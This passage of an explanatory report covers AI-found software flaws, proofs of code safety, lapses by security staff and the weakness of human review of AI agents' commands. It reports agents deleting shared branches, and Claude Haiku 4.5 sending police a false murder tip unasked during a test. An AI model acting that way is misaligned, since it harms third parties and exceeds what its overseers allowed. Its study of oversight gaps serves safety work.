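Wrong answers also lowered scores. Theori came third, and only 32% of its fixes were valid. Without the penalty for invalid fixes, it would have finished second, with about 227 points instead of 211.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so that they could secure their software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in about a month these partners found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June.

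These numbers don't show how much better the new model was at finding flaws, because the partners were also searching much harder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

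The gain in finding flaws was less clear. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws among 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The curl library, which transfers data over the internet, is a useful check because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems there, but only one proved to be a security flaw, and its severity was low.

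Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it makes fewer false reports and is better at identifying which flaws matter. Skill at exploiting flaws helps with both, since a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real.

Newer models have improved further. In FrontierCyber, a test by Irregular, models attack current, off-the-shelf software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

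| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database program, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server.

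Before these results, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability in Astra. A model can reach that level by building working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help. Astra solved none of Irregular's elite challenges, which suggests that it could not yet do this.

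### From discovery to installed fix

Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit. Defenders have to confirm that the flaw is real and report it privately to the software's maintainers, who then write, test and release a fix that every user has to install. By convention, whoever found the flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner.

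Anthropic's dashboard shows how far its findings in open-source software had got by 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fix released | 629 |

About one in eight of the reported flaws had a fix, and the dashboard does not track how many users had installed the fixes. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review. It had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Some of the others were already known, but many were waiting because Anthropic and its partners could not write reports fast enough.

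The backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 26,153 possible flaws and 421 fixes on the same dashboard about two months earlier. Between the two counts, Claude models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while maintainers released 208 more fixes.

Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with many poor AI-written bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

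#### How many of the reports are false?

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, which seems inconsistent with the result for curl, where one finding out of five was a real flaw. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's figure counts bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach that part of the code. The figure measures how often Claude found a real bug, even though a maintainer may have gained nothing from the report.

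Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, points out that Anthropic's public record of individual findings listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Inflated ratings make it harder for a maintainer who has time for only ten reports to pick the most important ones.

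In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had fixes and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but outsiders can therefore check only a small part of the results.

False reports waste much less of an attacker's time than a maintainer's because, as Chismon argues, an exploit either works or doesn't. A maintainer with 100 reports has to check them and then fix every real flaw among them. The National Academies expect AI to shorten the attacker's work more than the defender's.

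### Can defenders use up the supply of flaws?

Optimists argue that a program contains a limited number of old flaws and that its makers can search for them first. The makers have the source code, and they can check new code before anyone else sees it. The RUSI commentary compares AI search to the hacking tools that became popular in the 2000s, which became standard equipment for both attackers and defenders. On this view, the danger is mostly in the period before defenders catch up.

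The curl result supports the optimists, because a stronger model found very little in code that other tools had already searched thoroughly. Firefox is less encouraging. After Mozilla had searched it with one model, a stronger one found hundreds more flaws. Programmers also keep writing new code, with new mistakes in it.

Pessimists reply that finding a flaw is not enough, because attackers can exploit it until users install the fix. Releasing a fix can even increase the danger for users who are slow to install it, since attackers can compare the new code with the old and see what changed.

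A small calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose attackers find a flaws per month in some program. Defenders find a share c of the same flaws at the same time, and users then take L months to install the fixes. The attackers can use the remaining flaws for T months, until somebody else discovers them. At any moment, the average number of flaws that attackers can use is

a × [cL + (1 − c)T].

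In the table, T is 24 months. All the numbers are assumptions, chosen only to show how the parts interact.

| Situation | Flaws attackers find per month | Share defenders also find | Months to install fixes | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI search | 1 | 10% | 6 | 22 |
| Before AI search, faster installation | 1 | 10% | 1 | 22 |
| Both sides use AI | 10 | 90% | 6 | 78 |
| Both sides use AI, faster installation | 10 | 90% | 1 | 33 |
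| Most old flaws are gone | 1 | 90% | 1 | 3 |

Before AI search, installing fixes faster makes almost no difference, because defenders know about so few of the flaws attackers can use. When both sides start using AI, attackers have more than three times as many usable flaws as before, even though defenders find nine in ten of them. Installing fixes faster then helps a great deal. Once most of the old flaws are gone and attackers find only one a month again, defenders are much better off than at the start. This matches the National Academies' expectation that AI will favour attackers in the near term and may favour defenders later.

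A head start also helps defenders. If defenders in the third row found their share of the flaws six months before the attackers did, users would have installed the fixes in time, and the number of usable flaws would fall from 78 to 24. Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders this kind of head start.

The hardest number to estimate is c. Two searchers sometimes find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18 real flaws in DARPA's final. The overlap is probably larger when attackers and defenders use the same model, since copies of a model tend to miss the same flaws.

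Even in the last row, attackers have at least one usable flaw about 96% of the time, if discoveries are independent. Precautions that stop an intruder from spreading would still matter for a company that runs this program.

### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Defenders can also prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of finding them one by one. Galois, a company that does this work, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can make such proofs cheap enough to replace the race to patch. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

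The work began with existing fuzzing tests for these libraries. A fuzzing test tries as many inputs as time allows and looks for crashes. Claude's task was to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. A fuzzer that tried a million inputs per second would need more than 500,000 years to try every possible input of just eight bytes.

If a library had a bug, its proof could not succeed until somebody fixed the bug. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The finished proofs totaled about 180 million lines.

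Nobody could read that much, but nobody has to, because a proof checker, a fairly small program, goes through every step and rejects any proof with a mistake in it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Claude's lapses while writing a proof only add time. The programmer's old lapses matter less too. If somebody forgot to check a length and this could crash the test program, the proof fails and exposes the mistake.

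#### What the proofs leave uncovered

The guarantee covers only 239 entry points into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), so code that the tests never reach may still contain flaws. It also holds only if a mathematical model of the computer and operating system is accurate. The proofs concern code compiled for RISC-V chips, while most laptops and servers use x86 chips. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof that covers the whole run of an x86 program, but work on those chips is at an earlier stage.

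A program can also be insecure without crashing. Anthropic's dashboard includes a flaw in the messaging program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers while the program kept running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs and explains that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. To rule them out, somebody has to write down exactly what the program should and shouldn't allow.

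AI agents can prove security properties of some important software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used them to prove properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, including that its initial exchange of keys stays secret. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that define "secure" and describe how the chip behaves, which the checker has to accept without proof. An error in those lines could leave a real flaw in the software despite a valid proof, so people need to read them very carefully. But that is far less to review than the full proof, and the reviewers can do it when they are rested.

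Proofs about code also don't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. When a proof leads to a fix, users still have to install it.

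## Security staff: how often people lapse and how work can be arranged around it

Even flawless code lets in an intruder with a valid password, and staff sometimes type their passwords into fake websites or overlook the alerts that follow. Psychologists began to measure such lapses during the Second World War.

### Attention over a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why trained radar operators on patrol were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory. People watched a hand move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump.

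In Mackworth's experiments, observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments, the fall was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all helped.

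Wandering attention only partly explains the decline. A watcher who has seen few signals may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which is reasonable when signals are rare but leads to more misses. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies that link the decline both to this caution and to momentary lapses. But in some experiments people watched as many as 36 sources at once for hours and got little or no worse, though they missed signals throughout. Reading alerts may be more like those experiments than like watching Mackworth's dial, because each alert needs a decision.

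### Rare targets

The rarity of targets seems to do more harm than time on watch. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target, the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Experience does not remove the problem, since radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

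Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested whether people miss rare targets because their attention lapses. Sixty people looked for a coloured T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. The T appeared half the time for some participants and a tenth of the time for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The participants were members of the public doing a dull task at home for £12, so the share may be lower among analysts who care about the result. Still, the study is unusually direct evidence that a common kind of error comes from lapses rather than a lack of skill.

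Far fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts a security team receives are related to a successful attack. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre. The centre's tools produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about one in 10,000 was related to a successful attack. Nearly half correctly reported activity that had an innocent explanation, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed.

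If all nine members of the centre's security team had worked eight hours every day and only read alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds for each alert at the lower volume and two seconds at the higher. Software has dealt with some of the alerts by itself since 2020. Under such conditions, most unread alerts result from a lack of time rather than from lapses.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether frequent false alarms also make people worse at judging the alerts they do read. Volunteers at a university each judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half the alarms were false in one group and 86% in the other.

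| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms caught (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The people with more false alarms caught about as many real ones, but they were slower and passed on many more false ones to be safe. The result offers limited reassurance because that group had only seven real alarms to find, the session lasted under an hour, and 86% of their alarms were false, compared with 99.99% at the supercomputing centre. In an earlier experiment with malicious emails, detection suffered only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

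Good figures on how often working analysts miss real alerts are hard to find. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define a measure of how far accuracy drops over a shift, but they cite only analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports as evidence of such a drop.

The supercomputing centre's records show that missing one alert does not always mean missing the attack. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an intruder got into a badly configured database server and used it to attack other machines, which set off more than 1,000 alerts. An analyst could have overlooked hundreds of them and still caught the intruder. But analysts could not have found four of the 11 successful attacks in those years through network alerts, however carefully they read them.

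### What phishing training achieves

Employees outside the security team face a version of the rare-target problem in their inboxes. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent each employee one fake phishing email a month, from a set of ten. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

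Training lowered the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about a change to the vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken the mandatory annual security course clicked as often as those who had taken it much earlier.

One reason is that few people read the training. Over half the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with. An earlier trial with 14,000 employees at another organisation found no benefit from this kind of training and some sign of harm.

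By the end, 56% of the employees had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click, at the trial's average rate of about 13% per email, roughly 67% would have clicked at least once over eight emails. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the clicks did not come mainly from a careless few whom the hospital could find and retrain. Some clicks were surely lapses by people who knew better, while others came from people who would have been fooled even when fully alert, and the trial cannot separate the two.

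Breach figures mix even more things together. Verizon, which publishes a yearly count and also sells security services, found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, as TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* reports. That figure doesn't measure lapses, because the human element includes more than employees' mistakes. In the previous year's edition, which DomainTools summarises, its largest part was the abuse of login details, at 32%. Deception accounted for 23% and errors for 14%, with some overlap. An intruder who logs in with a password stolen from another company two years ago may not be exploiting anything an employee did that day. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers the year to October 2025, 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, more than began with stolen passwords.

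### Which jobs need someone who never slips?

A lapse is disastrous only if the task requires a person, nobody can undo the mistake, and no other defense stops the intruder. Few security tasks meet all three conditions.

| Task | Can the company undo a lapse? | Is there a second barrier? | Can a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an email is genuine | Sometimes | Yes, if a stolen password is useless | Partly |
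| Reading a routine alert | Often, if the intruder sets off more | Yes, if the network limits where an intruder can go | Mostly |
| Disconnecting a suspect laptop | Yes, within minutes | Yes, the user will complain if it was a mistake | Yes |
| Giving every laptop its own administrator password | Yes, until an intruder finds the one left out | Yes, if somebody checks later | Yes |
| Resetting the login of a caller who claims to be an employee | Only until the caller uses it | Only if staff ring back on a known number | Partly |
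| Deleting data and its backups | No | Only if another copy is out of the same person's reach | It can enforce a delay |

Resetting logins and deleting backups come closest to requiring staff to make no mistakes, mostly because nobody has designed the procedures better. Delaying deletions by 24 hours gives staff time to cancel a mistaken one before the data is lost. Requiring a second person's approval can also prevent serious damage, if that person checks the request rather than trusting the first.

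Some decisions are hard to protect from human lapses. An engineer who must decide at night whether to shut down a hospital's network during an attack may have no way to undo the choice, no time for a second opinion and no program fit to decide. Organisations should give such decisions to rested people and make sure they come up rarely.

### An example: 400 staff and 4,000 messages

Suppose a company has 400 employees, and each receives ten convincing phishing emails a year, or 4,000 in all. If 10% of the emails get a click, a typical rate in the hospital trial, and one click in five leads to a password being typed into the fake site, the company loses 80 passwords a year. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, because the trial did not measure it.

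If training cuts the click rate by 1.7 percentage points, the organization loses 66 passwords in the year. If the attackers have only weak emails that fool 1.8% of recipients, it still loses 14. For a 90% chance of losing none in the year, employees could give away a password no more than about once in 38,000 messages, a rate far lower than any training has achieved.

Now the company replaces passwords with login keys. A key is a small device, or a protected part of a phone or laptop, that holds a separate secret for each website. At login, the browser passes the site's address to the key, and the key signs a one-time challenge for that address alone. A false site has a different address, so it can't get a signature that the real site will accept. The theft fails even if the employee is tired or hurried and completely fooled. A code sent by text message is weaker, because an employee can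 type it into the false site and the attacker can use it on the real one a few seconds later.

| Arrangement | Usable logins stolen per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords alone | 80 | Practically 100% |
| Passwords alone, with training | 66 | Practically 100% |
| Keys, but 20 employees can still use a password | 4 | 98% |
| Keys, but one employee can still use a password | 0.2 | 18% |
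| Keys for everybody, no passwords accepted | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all the remaining damage comes from the exceptions. A company that gives keys to 95% of its staff cuts the number of logins it loses by 95%, but it will almost certainly still lose at least one, which may be all the attacker needs.

The zero in the last row applies only to this kind of theft. The 400 clicks still happen, and some could install malicious software. An intruder may also take over a session after the employee has logged in, or ring the help desk and ask for a new key. Once employees use keys, the help desk's reset procedure becomes one of the company's more important barriers, so it needs the call back to a known number.

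### Making lapses rarer

Shift design can affect how often people lapse. Mackworth's results support short spells of watching with other work in between. The National Academies note that people are especially poor at watching for rare signals after disrupted sleep, which is a reason not to put the dullest work on the night shift. The gain is likely to be modest. If half an hour of watching lowers a person's accuracy by about a tenth, a perfect rota can restore only about that much, and it doesn't make real attacks any less rare.

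Planted test alerts make attacks seem less rare. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and immediately tells screeners when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested the principle in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), using 102 students who searched for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with known targets into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra ones, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

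Bursts of frequent targets with feedback are one of the few remedies that work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays, and only these bursts helped, though false alarms rose in that experiment.

Security teams that planted alerts would face two difficulties. In a further experiment by Becker and colleagues, the students mainly got better at finding whichever target the planted displays contained, so alerts modelled on last year's attacks may do little to help analysts spot this year's. Teams would also need many planted alerts to match the experiment, where the extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. An analyst who reads 200 alerts, one of them real, would need about 65 planted ones to reach 25%, and reading them would take up a quarter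 of the day. Using fewer may help, but the experiment does not show how much.

Even a few planted alerts also let a company measure how often its analysts miss alerts, which most companies can only guess. If analysts overlook five of 50, the company knows that they miss roughly a tenth of alerts of that kind, and it can compare the day shift with the night shift.

### Making lapses matter less

Login keys don't reduce how often people lapse, but they remove most of the resulting harm. Least privilege, the rule that an account should be able to do only what its owner's job requires, also limits the harm. An intruder who steals a login does much less damage if it opens one team's files than if it opens everything. The support for this rule comes more from investigators' experience than from trials. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Matt Bromiley, an incident responder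 who teaches for SANS, describes an intruder who went from looking around to spreading within minutes. The victims later wished they had restricted the accounts their software used, so that the intruder could not have spread so far from the first foothold.

Under pre-authorised containment, managers agree in advance to the automatic disconnection that Hutchins recommends and to locking the user's account at the same time, so nobody has to debate either step at night. The supercomputing centre has had a similar rule since 2020, under which a router automatically blocks the source of some alerts. Yang and colleagues did not test how many attacks this stopped, so the case is evidence that such a rule can run for years in a working organisation, but little evidence of its benefit.

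The lost working time is easier to estimate. If a rule wrongly disconnects two office laptops a week for an hour each, the company loses about 100 hours of work a year. Hutchins asks in the MalwareTech essay what an employee could be doing in those few minutes that would be worth a ransomed network. That is a fair question about an office laptop but not about the computer that runs an operating theatre, so such machines need a separate rule.

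He also suggests a way to test whether any of this works. The company gives a team of testers an ordinary employee's laptop and login, as if that employee had already fallen for a phishing email, and sees whether they can reach the data a criminal would want. If the testers get through only when an analyst misses an alert, the company has learned that its defense depends on analysts never missing one.

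### Giving analysts less to read

Analysts have fewer chances to overlook an alert when they receive fewer of them, and the easiest way to reduce the number may be to write better detection rules. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused much more work for analysts when the rules did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, or sent a new alert each time the same event repeated. Improving the rules at a working security centre reduced the workload without losing coverage.

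AI triage goes further and sorts the alerts themselves. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a model that combines many weak signals at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It picked out all 592 attacks in the data with only two false alarms. Attacks that nobody had identified could not be counted, however, and few other systems have had a comparable test. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI alert screening and found that only a few had evidence from real operations.

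A more precise triage tool saves analysts time and also keeps them alert. If one in 10,000 alerts comes from a real attack, a tool that keeps 99% of real alerts and discards 99% of false ones leaves the analyst with about 100 false alerts and one real one. That workload is bearable, but only about one alert in a hundred is real, and Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of targets at that rate. If analysts did the same, they and the tool together would catch 69% of real alerts. A tool that discarded 99.9% of false alerts would leave about ten, and the real one would no longer be so rare.

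One objection to AI triage is that it replaces human errors with machine errors. Help Net Security reports that in the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 security and IT professionals, 63% described significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response. Two-thirds had followed AI guidance in a wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% had done so more than twenty times. The National Academies add in their 2026 review that attackers may manipulate automated decisions, and that the resulting errors can spread through a chain of automated steps.

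A triage tool's errors are also more likely to be blind spots, so it may discard the same kind of alert every day. Analysts can catch this by reading a random sample of the discarded alerts. If a tool discards 10,000 alerts a day and 20 of them are the same mistake, an analyst who samples 100 a day has an 18% chance of seeing the mistake on any one day and an 86% chance within ten days. That is fast enough to repair a persistent fault but far too slow to stop an attack in progress, so a company that adopts triage still needs the keys, the restricted accounts and the automatic disconnection.

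Triage might also dull analysts' skills. Analysts who no longer read ordinary alerts get less practice at recognizing them, and they may need that skill when the tool fails. None of these studies followed analysts long enough to measure such a loss. However, some older evidence suggests that triage could improve skills, because people who trained on alarms that were often real later judged a new set better than people who trained on mostly false alarms. A queue with more real attacks could therefore be better training than the unsorted queue it replaces. As a precaution, a team can have each analyst work through some unsorted alerts every week, which also provides the sample of discarded alerts.

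The professionals in the SANS survey ranked behavioural detection, user awareness training, review by human analysts and "zero trust" (checking every request, even one from inside the network) as the most effective defences against attacks that use AI. They ranked controls designed specifically for AI threats last. This only partly supports Help Net Security's reading of the results as a vote for the sceptical human, because behavioural detection is software and zero trust is a way of building a network so that it depends less on anyone's judgement. The survey also records opinions, not results, and its respondents' faith in awareness training conflicts with the best trial available, in which Ho and colleagues found a benefit of only 1.7 points.

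## People who oversee AI systems

Security analysts look for intruders who want to do harm, but many other people now watch AI agents that are meant to help them. A programmer who uses a coding agent, for example, may have to approve or refuse each command before the agent runs it.

Nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless, so a reviewer may miss the rare harmful ones, just as people often miss rare targets in searches. The reviewer also sees only what the agent's software displays. For example, a message may show a command that deletes a branch (a separate line of work on a program's code) but not that a colleague still needs that branch.

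An agent can do damage without being hostile. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have been somebody else's.

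A harmful action does damage by itself once a reviewer approves it, whereas an analyst's missed alert does harm only if there is an intruder to exploit it.

### Ten harmful requests among 10,000

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and ten of them are harmful. A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful requests has a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.95^10). If weeks of approving requests lower the reviewer's catch rate to 60%, that chance rises to 99.4%, and the average number missed rises from 0.5 to 4. To have a 90% chance of catching all ten, the reviewer would have to catch about 99% of harmful requests.

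This assumes the ten mistakes are unrelated. If they are all the same mistake, a reviewer with a 95% chance of recognising it has only a 5% chance of missing any, but any miss would include all ten.

Reading each request carefully for a minute would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks, while glancing at each for three seconds would take a little over eight hours. People use agents to save time, so most will probably just glance at the requests.

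That can even be sensible. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and repairing the damage takes ten hours, a perfect one-minute check saves an average of 36 seconds, less than the minute it takes. If the damage would take 1,000 hours to repair, the same check saves an average of an hour. A reviewer should therefore spend the time on the few requests that could do great damage, but these are hard to pick out when the software shows the same prompt for every command.

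### Why people stop checking

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. A company automates a job because a machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. People are bad at watching for hours when almost nothing happens. They also get out of practice at the job, but have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

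Later experiments largely support her view. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews studies of two related failures. *Complacency* means checking an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice instead of one's own judgement, for example by following a wrong recommendation or overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

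A programmer approving an agent's commands is usually in the middle of other work, which is the condition that produces complacency.

### How often users really review

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. These users are not necessarily careless, since a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.9%. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to disagree with it. But a user may reject a plan because it is not what they wanted, which is easier to see than whether a command is dangerous.

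Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or turned off future permission requests for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, which uses an AI model to decide whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

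The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit may explain the fall, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Neither possibility explains why testers missed five in six dangerous commands at the start. They approved dangerous commands so often that most of them were probably not reviewing the requests at all, rather than having occasional lapses.

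A human second reviewer would have added very little here. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16, so some commands probably looked harmless to both the testers and the check.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are at work. The testers were not working on their own code, and they risked nothing by approving the wrong command. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it would make the automated check the default.

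It did find a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What European law asks of an overseer

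Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
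- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

None of this applies yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the duties that the Commission proposed to postpone, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final amendments were in force by 29 July 2026. As Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out, the high-risk rules now start in two stages:

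| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, and safety parts of products, covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both categories. The amendments also weakened a related duty that covers more AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a set level.

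Much of Article 14 concerns what the overseer must be able to do, and a competent person with a well-designed screen can do all of it. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment could read and refuse each command, and they still let through six of every seven dangerous ones. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions fail to prevent automation bias, being aware of it doesn't remove it either. A second reviewer may not help as much as lawmakers hoped, since working in pairs was among the remedies that failed in Wolfe's search experiments.

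A company could give its overseers every power listed in Article 14 and still have poor oversight. The strongest argument against such a company rests on the word "effectively", but the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. A company could measure the share its overseers catch by planting harmful requests, as Anthropic did. It could meet the aim of the law much more easily by giving each overseer a few important decisions, with enough time and information to make them, than by asking them to approve thousands of requests.

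A stop button also needs somebody to press it in time. Filling in and sending an online form takes an agent a few seconds.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, though nobody had asked it to deceive them. In an automated test, the model was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, and one page had a form for tips.

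Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The company believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

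The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October, after 81 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them. The website had marked it as spam and never passed it on, so an ordinary filter prevented most of the harm while neither Anthropic nor the police knew about the tip.

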